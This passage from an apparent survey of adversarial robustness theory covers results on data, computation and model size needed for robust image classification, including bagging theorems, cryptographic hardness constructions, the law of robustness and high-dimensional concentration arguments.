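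The size of the gap depends on the perturbation budget. When the budget is below about *d*<sup>−1/4</sup>/4, which is 0.03 for *d* = 3,072, one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

### A second model without the gap

Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all either −1 or +1. Each coordinate agrees with the class centre slightly more than half the time, or about 63% of the time for *d* = 3,072 if the constant is 1. As before, one example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs about √*d* examples to be robust.

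The difference disappears if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 can't flip its sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. One example is then enough for robust accuracy. The amount of data needed for robust learning therefore depends on the kind of data, even when two tasks are equally easy for ordinary learning.

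The second model resembles MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues gave a network a fixed first layer that approximately rounds pixel values, the network needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colours vary over the whole range.

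According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, for linear classifiers, the gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions when the budget is similar to the distance between the classes, and disappears when the budget is much smaller. People can still recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that the budget is rarely large enough to change a picture's class. But no linear classifier sorts photographs well, so the result doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10.

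### Experiments with fewer pictures

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether real pictures behave like the first model by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers). For each subset size, they kept the best result across several amounts of training and network sizes, to measure the limits of the data rather than of one network.

On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on unaltered images. SVHN is large enough to show both kinds of accuracy levelling off, and accuracy on unaltered images did so with far fewer training images. CIFAR-10 is too small to show both levelling off. A network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images resisted attacks on nearly all of them but on only 47% of test images, though it classified about 87% of unaltered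 test images correctly.

Schmidt and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. The experiments support that cautious version of the claim. They show that adversarially trained networks need more data. Unlike the theorem, they can't show that every learner needs more.

### The reply that few examples are enough in principle

Bubeck and colleagues replied in 2018 that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Suppose a learner has *N* candidate classifiers and knows that at least one is robust. It tests every candidate on *n* training examples under the worst permitted attack and keeps the best. A candidate that an attacker can fool on a share *r* of inputs has a probability of (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> of surviving all *n* tests. Ruling out all the bad candidates takes only about (log *N*)/*r* examples, which is manageable even when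 *N* is enormous.

The two-Gaussian model has roughly 2<sup>*d*</sup> possible versions, so the method needs on the order of *d* examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning, but only by a factor of up to √*d*, far less than the exponential growth that would make learning infeasible.

"Relatively few" examples can still be a lot. For *d* = 3,072 and a robust error of 10%, the formula gives about 21,000 examples if the constants are ignored, and for an error of 1% it gives about 210,000. A network with 36 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, has so many possible settings that the same formula gives billions. These numbers are enough to guarantee the error rate, but a learner may need far fewer examples, as in the Gaussian model, where 55 were enough. Still, the argument doesn't rule out that robustness on photographs needs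 ten or a hundred times the data in CIFAR-10. Testing every candidate would also take impossibly long, which is a problem of computation rather than data.

### How adversarial training can fail on a simple class

Robust empirical risk minimisation picks the classifier with the fewest errors on attacked training examples. It is an idealised form of adversarial training because it always finds both the best classifier in the set and the worst attack. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that even this ideal version can fail on very simple sets of classifiers, however much data it has.

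They measured simplicity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "answer +1 to the right of this point on a line, and −1 to the left" can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never label the left one +1 and the right one −1, so their VC dimension is 1. The linear classifiers in the two-Gaussian model have a VC dimension of *d*.

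In ordinary learning, VC dimension determines how much data a learner needs for the worst-case distribution of examples. If a set of classifiers has VC dimension *v* and one of them makes no errors, the best learner needs about *v*/η examples to reach an error rate of η. Picking any classifier in the set that fits the training examples does almost as well.

That simple strategy is a proper learner, which means it always returns a classifier from the given set. An improper learner can return any classifier, such as a majority vote among several. Robust learning sometimes requires an improper learner, which is rarely true of ordinary learning.

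The counterexample works as follows:

1. All the pictures belong to class +1, and they are so far apart that no altered version of one is also an altered version of another.
2. Each classifier answers +1 everywhere near these pictures except at a few secret points, where it answers −1. Each secret point lies within the attacker's budget of some picture, and no two classifiers share one.
3. The VC dimension is at most 1. Two secret points of the same classifier always get the same label, and two secret points of different classifiers never both get −1.
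4. The secret points can lie beside many different selections of pictures. A classifier with none beside the training pictures may still have them beside many others, and the training data give no hint of which.

For any number of training examples, every proper learner fails on a large enough set of this kind. Some classifier in the set is perfectly robust, but with probability at least 1/7 the learner returns one that an attacker can fool on more than 1/8 of pictures. Montasser and colleagues joined such sets into a single set with a VC dimension of 1, on which no amount of data is enough for a proper learner.

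An improper learner can easily avoid this problem because it may use a classifier outside the set. It can answer +1 everywhere, which would be perfect here. It can also take a majority vote among any three different classifiers that fit the training pictures, because at most one of them can be wrong at any secret point and the other two outvote it.

The example is contrived, but it shows the same failure as networks trained on CIFAR-10, which resist attacks on training pictures but not on new ones. Montasser and colleagues also found an improper learner that works for every set with a finite VC dimension, but their guarantee required an amount of data that grew exponentially with the VC dimension. For the next seven years, no one knew whether robustness could require exponentially more data than ordinary accuracy.

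### The 2026 theorems on voting

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, closed most of this gap in August with bagging, a technique from 1996. Bagging trains the same kind of model on many random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. Montasser proved that when each model is trained by robust empirical risk minimisation, the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension.

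In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published an independent proof with a simpler way of resampling. Each training run includes each example with a probability of one half. If some classifier in the set is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed is

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta}\right)$$

where η is the permitted robust error, δ is the permitted chance that learning fails, and *O* hides a constant factor. The best possible formula for ordinary learning is the same. It holds for any definition of what the attacker may change, as long as the learner knows it. Hanneke and Shaeiri also matched the best ordinary rate when no classifier in the set is perfectly robust, a case in which Montasser's bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

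Their proof for the perfectly robust case needs little more than counting. They start with *m* training examples and consider one model trained on each possible subset, 2<sup>*m*</sup> models in all. For each example, they take the vote of the models that never saw it and check whether an attacker could make that vote wrong by altering the example. They call the number of examples where this is possible *q*, and fix one harmful altered picture for each. They aim to show that *q* is at most 60*v*.

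1. Half of all subsets omit a given example. For each of the *q* vulnerable examples, at least half of the models from those subsets get its altered picture wrong, since the vote is wrong. That is at least a quarter of all the models.
2. The average model therefore gets at least *q*/4 of the altered pictures wrong. Since no model can get more than *q* wrong, at least 1/16 of the models must each get *q*/5 or more wrong.
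3. The VC dimension limits how many different patterns of right and wrong answers the models can produce on the *q* altered pictures. If there are at most *M* patterns, some single pattern with at least *q*/5 errors must come from at least 1/(16*M*) of all subsets.
4. A model is right about every permitted alteration of an example it trained on. Any subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit all the examples whose altered pictures the pattern gets wrong. At most a share 2<sup>−*q*/5</sup> of subsets omit that many particular examples.
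5. Steps 3 and 4 together require 2<sup>*q*/5</sup> ≤ 16*M*. The left side grows exponentially with *q*, while *M* grows only like *q* to the power *v*. Above *q* = 60*v* the inequality is impossible.

For example, if *v* = 1 and *q* = 60, the models can produce at most 61 patterns, so at least 1 in 976 subsets would have to produce the same pattern with 12 or more errors. But only 1 in 4,096 subsets omits 12 particular examples, so there can't be 60 vulnerable examples.

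A new example is in the same position as one left out of training, so the chance that an attacker can fool the vote on it is at most about 60*v*/*m*. Combining votes over different portions of the data turns this average bound into one that holds with high probability.

The vote works because the attacker has to find one altered picture that fools half the models at once. To fool a single model, the attacker needs only an altered picture that the model misclassifies, and the training data may not show which pictures those are.

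### Why the theorems are compatible

The Gaussian result compares how much data ordinary and robust learning need on the same distribution, while the 2026 theorems compare how much each needs on its own worst-case distribution. The table applies both results to linear classifiers with *d* = 3,072 and omits constants.

| | Examples for ordinary accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
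| Two-Gaussian model | 1 | About 55 |
| Least favourable distribution | At least about 3,000 | The same, up to a constant factor |

The first row shows a large gap, but both of its entries are far below those in the second row. Ordinary learning needs so little data on the two-Gaussian task that robust learning can require 55 times as much and still need little by worst-case standards.

This refutes the strongest form of the data explanation, which holds that robustness inherently needs more examples than ordinary accuracy. A weaker form is still possible, in which photographs are like the two-Gaussian model, where ordinary accuracy needs unusually few examples but robustness does not. CIFAR-10 is certainly far from a worst case for ordinary learning. The VC dimension of a network can exceed its number of parameters, so worst-case theory would require many millions of pictures, yet ordinary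 training reaches 95% accuracy with 50,000. The 2018 comparison is therefore closer to the benchmark than the 2026 one, and the experiments with fewer pictures are consistent with it.

The theorems also strengthen the suspicion that robust learning needs more data partly because its methods use data inefficiently. Training a single robust model can waste information that a vote among several models would use. If this is also true of real networks, some of the delay in making them robust was avoidable. Bagging was already more than twenty years old in 2019, when Montasser and colleagues urged researchers to consider improper learners, and the 2026 proof is elementary.

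### The cost in training runs

Learning from less data takes more computation. A vote over every subset is impossible, but a vote over a random sample of subsets is enough. Montasser showed that the number of training runs needed is about the dual VC dimension. This reverses the roles of classifiers and inputs, so it is the largest number of classifiers that can give every possible combination of answers as the input varies. For linear classifiers it equals the VC dimension, and for some kinds of network it is a polynomial in the VC dimension. At worst, it is 2<sup>*v*+1</sup> − 1 for a VC dimension of *v*, or 2,047 when *v* is 10.

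Montasser also proved that some sets of classifiers require this many runs. With fewer, there are pairs of inputs that need opposite answers, but each trained model gives both inputs in a pair the same answer, so no combination of the models can distinguish them, even with unlimited training data. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three models is enough for the best possible rate.

The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. But even one run of adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and the theorem assumes that each run finds the best robust classifier in the set. The lower bound also applies only to learners that use robust training as a black box and combine its results, so a method that changes the training itself might need fewer runs.

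### Votes among real networks

Researchers tried bagging against adversarial examples long before these proofs. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that groups of networks kept 52–67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one attack, while single networks fell to 16–30%. Bagging did better than varying only the networks' random starting points. But the attacks were weak by later standards, and the groups did not decide by majority vote.

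In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues came closer to the setting of the theorems. They combined three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one using plain adversarial training, one using TRADES and one using a variant called MART. Adding up the networks' output scores gave a robust accuracy of only 51.9%, because the plain network was often confidently wrong and outweighed the other two. A majority vote gave 57.3%, compared with 54.9% for the best single network. Choosing the best three networks from a pool of seven raised the vote's accuracy to 59.8%. At the time, the best public model trained only on CIFAR-10's own images scored 56.17%.

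A vote has no gradient to follow, so Devvrit and colleagues designed several attacks for networks that vote. At each step, one of these attacks targets the network that is least confident among those still giving the right answer. They report accuracy under whichever attack lowers it most, but other researchers had broken several earlier defences that combined networks.

These networks differed in their training method, and each could learn from the whole training set. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's procedure, each network would see a random half of that set, about 25,000 pictures, which would probably make the network weaker on its own. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such a vote would help real networks, and nobody appears to have published a test as of early December 2026.

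Voting among networks can help only if the same change doesn't fool most of them. In the two-Gaussian model, voting is useless because one attack defeats every learner that has seen too few examples. On CIFAR-10, the overlap is only partial. Devvrit and colleagues compared the directions of attacks on pairs of networks, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two networks trained with TRADES scored 0.49, and a TRADES network paired with a plain adversarially trained one scored 0.20. Voting can therefore help somewhat, but its measured gain of two to four points is much smaller than the nearly nine points that extra photographs added in the same year.

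## Whether robust learning needs too much computation or too large a model

A learner that tests every candidate classifier needs relatively few examples but far too much time. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that no faster search would work, and supported this view with an artificial task that is easy to learn but extremely slow to learn robustly.

### Learning from averages

According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), any proof that a learning task is hard for every algorithm currently needs unproven assumptions at least as strong as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

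Bubeck and colleagues avoided such assumptions by considering only algorithms that fit the statistical query model. In this model the learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function of an input and its label, such as "1 if the label is ship and the top-left pixel is blue, otherwise 0", and receives the function's average over all the data, with an error of up to τ. It then chooses another function. Someone with about *T*/τ² examples can answer *T* such queries.

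Most familiar training methods fit the model. Bubeck and colleagues list logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent as examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, moves the parameters along an average of gradients. Adversarial training fits too, because the attack on each picture depends only on that picture, its label and the current network, so each step still uses an average over pictures. Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't fit, because it compares each new picture with individual training pictures.

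### How to hide a robust classifier

The construction starts with two ways of drawing a single number at random:

- **Class A:** −1 or +1, each with probability 1/2.
- **Class B:** 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each.

The two classes share no values, so a single number is enough to tell them apart. But in both classes the number averages 0, its square averages 1 and its cube averages 0, as for a standard Gaussian. The classes first differ in the fourth power, which averages 1 in class A and 3 in class B. With more values, the first difference appears at a higher power. If one class has ten values and the other eleven, the averages in both match the Gaussian's through the 19th power. Bubeck and colleagues use many values and blur each one slightly.

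They then hide these numbers in a space of *d* dimensions:

1. Choose *k* directions at random and keep them secret.
2. Along each secret direction, draw the example's position from its own class's distribution. Along every other direction, draw it from a standard Gaussian, whatever the class.
3. Add one extra coordinate, which is 0 for class A and a small number ρ for class B.

Without an attacker, a linear classifier can use the extra coordinate alone and make no errors. But an attacker who can move an example by slightly more than ρ can make that coordinate useless, so a robust classifier has to use the secret directions. Anyone who knows them can check which class most of the *k* positions fit, and an attacker would have to shift many positions at once to change the answer. A learner with unlimited computation can find the directions from a number of examples proportional to *d*.

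A statistical-query learner can't find the secret directions efficiently. Both classes look almost perfectly Gaussian along any direction nearly at right angles to them, so a query gives useful information for only a tiny fraction of the exponentially many possible choices of secret directions. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the learner needs exponentially many queries, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

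The robust classifier in this task tolerates only fairly small changes. Their size can grow almost as fast as √(log *d*), while a typical example has length √*d*. Ignoring constants, these are about 2.8 and 55 for *d* = 3,072. An algorithm outside the model might also solve the task, though Bubeck and colleagues doubt it. The only problems known to be exponentially hard in the model but easy outside it involve solving linear equations in a special kind of finite arithmetic.

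### Hardness from cryptography

Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, one class consists of random strings of bits and the other of the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Only someone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can tell the classes apart. An extra coordinate again reveals the label to ordinary learners.

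Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the efficient robust classifier for this task tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits, however long the string. They built a sturdier task with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover a message after some bits have changed:

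1. Choose a secret key. The key defines a function *F* that gives one bit for each string *x*, and without the key these bits look random.
2. For class 0, write *x* followed by *F*(*x*). For class 1, write *x* followed by the opposite bit.
3. Encode the result with the error-correcting code and put the label in front.

An ordinary learner reads the label from the first bit. Once the attacker has overwritten that bit, the learner has to predict *F*, which no efficient algorithm can do without the key. A classifier that has the key can decode the string and check the final bit, even if the attacker has changed an eighth of the bits. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions), which most cryptography already depends on.

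They also built a task with no efficient robust classifier at all, by replacing *F* with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute. In another task, a learner can efficiently learn to generate new examples of both classes but still can't learn to classify them robustly. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, generated pictures gave some of the largest gains in robust accuracy.

### The win-win argument

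Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that a task has an efficient robust classifier but that no efficient algorithm can learn one. After an attacker alters examples of both classes, the robust classifier can still tell the classes apart, so they must differ greatly, but no efficient algorithm working from examples can distinguish them. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function. A task with certain further properties also yields a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secrets without first sharing a key.

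They call this a win-win result, because researchers get either an efficient way to learn a robust classifier or a new source of cryptography. They would be very surprised if cryptography emerged from a natural task such as sorting images. They therefore suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find it, and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet". If that is true of photographs, the obstacle is a missing algorithm, and better-aimed research might have found it sooner.

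This argument has two weaknesses. The proof counts a task as hard only if a single efficient attacker can keep every efficient learner at chance accuracy. Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10% and the best model scores 74%, so the benchmark isn't hard in this sense. The theorem doesn't apply to the more plausible possibility that efficient learners can reach 74% but not 95%. Degwekar and colleagues also warn that their definition of "efficient" includes any algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations. An algorithm that needed that many could meet the definition and still be impractical.

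### Hardness that hampers the attacker

Computational limits can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) starts from any task with a vulnerable classifier and attaches a short digital signature to each input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The classifier rejects an input as tampered with if its signature doesn't match.

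An attacker who alters the input therefore has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with unlimited time could find one by trying every possible signature. In the full construction, each input also carries the key for checking its signature, protected by an error-correcting code so that a small change can't replace it with the attacker's key. Garg and colleagues also built a two-class task in which the classifier must always give an answer. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, but an attacker with unlimited time can reduce its accuracy to chance.

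Photographs don't come with signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar could protect image classifiers. Defences that scramble the gradient also rely on harmful changes being hard to find, but without any proof that they are. Still, the signature construction suggests that certified defences may guarantee more than they need to, because they must rule out even harmful changes that no real attacker could find. Garg and colleagues propose guarantees against attackers with limited computing power, which might be easier to achieve.

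### The law of robustness

A robust classifier might also have to be too large to train. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness" that relates a model's size to its smoothness. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the model's output per unit of change in its input. If the constant is low, a small change to a picture can't change the output much. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives the law in this form, up to logarithmic factors:

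$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim h\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of values in each and *p* is the number of parameters. The labels must contain some random noise, and *h* is how far the model's training error falls below the level of that noise. A model with a positive *h* has memorised part of the noise.

The proof uses the fact that, on suitable data, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost every input. Such a function therefore matches the noise in *n* labels with a probability of only about *e*<sup>−*ndh*²/*L*²</sup>, where *L* is its Lipschitz constant. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*<sup>*p*</sup> different functions. For one of them to match the noise, *p* must be at least about *ndh*²/*L*², which rearranges to the formula above.

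A model with about *n* parameters can fit the examples, but its Lipschitz constant, ignoring *h*, is then at least about √*d*, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. Bringing the constant down to about 1 takes *n* × *d* parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

Researchers passed that size in 2020 with the WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. When both were later trained on the same images, it scored only 2.7 points higher than a network with 36 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the 2023 record with a network of 79 million parameters, about half the supposed minimum. Model size is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle on this benchmark.

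These results don't contradict the law, which gives a size that is necessary but may not be sufficient. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one kind of model stays fragile at every size, while another becomes robust at about *n* × *d* parameters. The comparison is also less direct for networks trained on generated pictures. With 300 million pictures, *n* × *d* is more than 900 billion, but the law applies only to models that memorise noise in their training labels, and a network that sees most of its training pictures only once or twice may memorise very little.

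### The effective dimension of photographs

The figure of 154 million also depends on how photographs vary. The law assumes that smooth functions are almost constant across the data, with exceptions as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. Peter extended it to data with more frequent exceptions, but the full law then holds only while the number of parameters is at most a modest multiple of *n*. For larger models, the guaranteed minimum falls to about *n* × √*d*. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption, and its most general bound requires only about *n* parameters.

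Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than 3,072 independent numbers could. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many variables it takes to describe the pictures in a collection, using the distances from each picture to its nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10 they found between 13 and 26, depending on how many neighbours they used. Peter notes that an effective dimension can replace *d* in the law, which gives the following minimum sizes for CIFAR-10 if constants and logarithmic factors are ignored:

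| Assumption about the pictures | Parameters needed for a smooth fit |
|---|---|
| 3,072 dimensions, exceptions as rare as in a Gaussian | 154 million |
| 3,072 dimensions, more frequent exceptions | 2.8 million |
| Effective dimension of 13 to 26, exceptions as rare as in a Gaussian | 0.65 to 1.3 million |
| No assumption except that pixel values are bounded | 50,000 |

The smallest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' study has 6 million parameters, so only the first row would rule out any of their networks. The third row is approximate because Pope and colleagues measured how many ways the pictures vary, which isn't quite the quantity in the law. An attacker can still change all 3,072 values in a picture, so a low effective dimension doesn't make defence easy.

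The link between smoothness and robustness has some experimental support. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that, for two types of network, higher robust accuracy went with lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models that output a class rather than a number, deriving the same *n* × *d* requirement. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law for two-layer networks up to a logarithmic factor, however large their weights. The same isn't true of deeper networks, since Bubeck and Sellke had already constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law.

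### Robust learning on Gaussian data

In November 2026, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) found a broad setting in which robustness requires little extra computation. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* studied inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, with labels that may follow any pattern. It compared their learner with the best classifier that keeps most inputs away from its decision boundary, meaning that for every distance *r*, at most a share *Kr* of inputs lies within *r* of the boundary.

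Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy of the best such classifier, but the classifier they returned could be fragile. The new algorithm returns a classifier whose error is within a chosen tolerance η of the best, and the fraction of inputs within distance *r* of its boundary is at most a constant times *Kr*.

An obvious approach, similar to TRADES, is to fit a polynomial to the labels and penalise it for varying too much within distance *r* of each example. But this requires finding the polynomial's largest value near a point, which is intractable in the worst case. Lange and colleagues avoided this search by adding a coordinate *a* to the polynomial, which becomes *Q*(*x*, *a*), with *Q*(*x*, 0) as the prediction. They require *Q* to rise with *a* at least as fast as it can change with *x*. The values *Q*(*x*, −*r*) and *Q*(*x*, *r*) are then lower and upper bounds on every prediction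 within distance *r* of *x*. The algorithm enforces this condition only approximately and smooths the polynomial to compensate. The idea of adding a coordinate came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

When *Kr* is no larger than about η, the running time is about *d* to the power *K*²/η². In the statistical query model, learning this class to the same accuracy without robustness takes about as long, so robustness adds almost nothing to the time. Even so, for *d* = 3,072, *K* = 1 and η = 0.1, the formula gives 3,072<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>349</sup> steps.

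Lange and colleagues asked whether accuracy and robustness inherently conflict on Gaussian data. Their algorithm learns a robust classifier that is as accurate as the best robust one, though a fragile classifier might still be more accurate. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds such a trade-off under different assumptions. For certain attacks, a method with the best possible guarantee of ordinary accuracy can't also have the best possible guarantee under attack. Lange and colleagues' result also depends on the Gaussian assumption, because without any assumption about the data, learning the class they studied can take exponentially many examples.

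### From constructed tasks to photographs

The constructed tasks prove that robust learning can be intractable even when ordinary learning is easy. Bubeck and colleagues said the most important test of their thesis was whether the same is true for natural data. They considered this especially difficult to determine because researchers don't agree on how to describe natural images mathematically. No result discussed here settles the question.

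In each of these tasks, the designer combined a fragile clue that reveals the label with a robust signal that an efficient learner can't find, so under attack the learner does barely better than chance. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, adversarial training reaches 74% accuracy under attack, so gradient descent can find much of the robust signal. Intractability could still explain the remaining errors, but showing this would require a different kind of theorem, about partly learnable tasks.

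Hardness proofs have also been poor predictors of how difficult ordinary image recognition is in practice. Bubeck and colleagues note that learning the functions that small neural networks compute is hard in the statistical query model. Yet gradient descent trains networks to classify more than 99% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Learning to classify photographs is evidently much easier than the worst case, and learning to classify them robustly may be too.

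Each additional point on the CIFAR-10 benchmark takes more computation than the last. This is more direct evidence of a computational obstacle, because it comes from real photographs, but it shows only that current methods need a lot of computation. The gains from better generated images suggest that at least part of the earlier limit came from the methods.

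## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Most arguments about data and computation assume that a robust classifier exists. In 2018 several teams used geometry to argue that none exists for some kinds of data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a region of modest size can lie close to almost every point, and the inputs a classifier gets wrong may form such a region. Each theorem depends on an assumption about how the data are spread, and measurements suggest that real images don't meet these assumptions.

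### The two-spheres experiment

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested the idea on a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

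They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, moving each altered point back onto its own sphere after every step. This kept the point's correct class the same, so any change in the network's answer was a mistake. The nearest mistake they found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 were 1.25 apart. Almost every point was near a mistake, even though mistakes were so rare that 20 million random samples hit none.

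In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors in the trained networks. The average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and at 0.18 in 500.

### Concentration of measure

The explanation is concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, nearly every point is a short distance from any region that holds a sizeable share of the total volume or probability.

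On a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√*n* in size. For *n* = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 0.018. Whichever direction we call north, a random point's height above the equator is one coordinate, so almost the whole sphere lies in a thin band around the equator. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, extending the northern hemisphere by 0.05 raises its share of the surface from 50% to 52.5%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same extension raises it to more than 98%.

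Now suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong. Of all regions of that size, the one farthest from the rest of the sphere on average is a cap around a pole. Heights follow a nearly Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so a cap holding 1% of the sphere has to reach down to a height of 2.33/√*n*. A typical point sits near the equator, at a height of about zero. The average distance *d* from a point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

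$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% in 3,072 dimensions, this gives 2.33/55.4, or about 0.04. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.09. The limit applies to every classifier, because it depends on how many points the classifier gets wrong and not on which ones.

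Changing every colour value in a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves the picture, treated as a vector, by about 6% of its length. If photographs were spread evenly over a sphere, a classifier that misclassified 1% of them would be vulnerable to changes of that size on most of them.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the two spheres, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. In all of them, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. They concluded that a network can become much more robust on this task only by making far fewer errors.

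### Three inevitability theorems

Other 2018 papers proved similar results for broader kinds of data.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that pictures come from a generator that turns *k* independent Gaussian numbers into an image. The generator must be smooth, so that similar lists of numbers give similar pictures. If its Lipschitz constant is *L* and no class holds more than half of the pictures, then the share of pictures whose label an attacker can change within a distance *r* is at least

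$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-r^2/(2L^2)}$$

For *r* = 2*L* this is 83%. Whether such a change is small depends on *k*. If the pictures are scaled to a typical length of √*k* and *L* is 1, the change has a length of 2, which is 2% of a picture's length when *k* is 10,000 but 20% when *k* is 100. The theorem therefore matters only if pictures vary in many independent ways. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers share many of their adversarial examples, which helps explain why attacks on one network often work on another.

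*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, generalised the result for spheres to any concentrated distribution, for classifiers that make at least some errors on unaltered inputs. Suppose every region that holds the same share of the data as the classifier's errors is expanded by the attacker's budget. The attacker's success rate is at least the share of the data in whichever expanded region contains the least. If the data are concentrated, even that region contains almost all of the data after a small expansion.

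Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated pictures as points in a cube, with each colour value between 0 and 1. Their theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered pictures. It assumes that no class is packed too densely into one part of the cube. Let *U* be the highest density of a class, where 1 means evenly spread over the whole cube. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, a random picture is either misclassified already or open to attack within Euclidean distance ε with a probability of at least

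$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected a slip in the original statement, and the exponent here follows that correction. For an evenly spread class and ε = 1.74, the distance from changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255, only about 7 pictures in a million could be safe.

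| Theorem | Classifiers it covers | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | All | Pictures are a smooth function of many independent Gaussian numbers |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Those that make some errors | The data are concentrated, as on a high-dimensional sphere |
| Shafahi and colleagues | All | No class is packed too densely |

The density assumption is very demanding. At ε = 1.74, the formula gives no guarantee once *U* passes about 150,000. A class exceeds that limit if its pictures avoid just 0.4% of the range of each colour value, because they then fill at most 0.996^3,072 of the space, which is less than one part in 200,000. Such a class would be almost as easy to attack as an evenly spread one, so we can't infer from the lack of a guarantee whether the pictures are safe.

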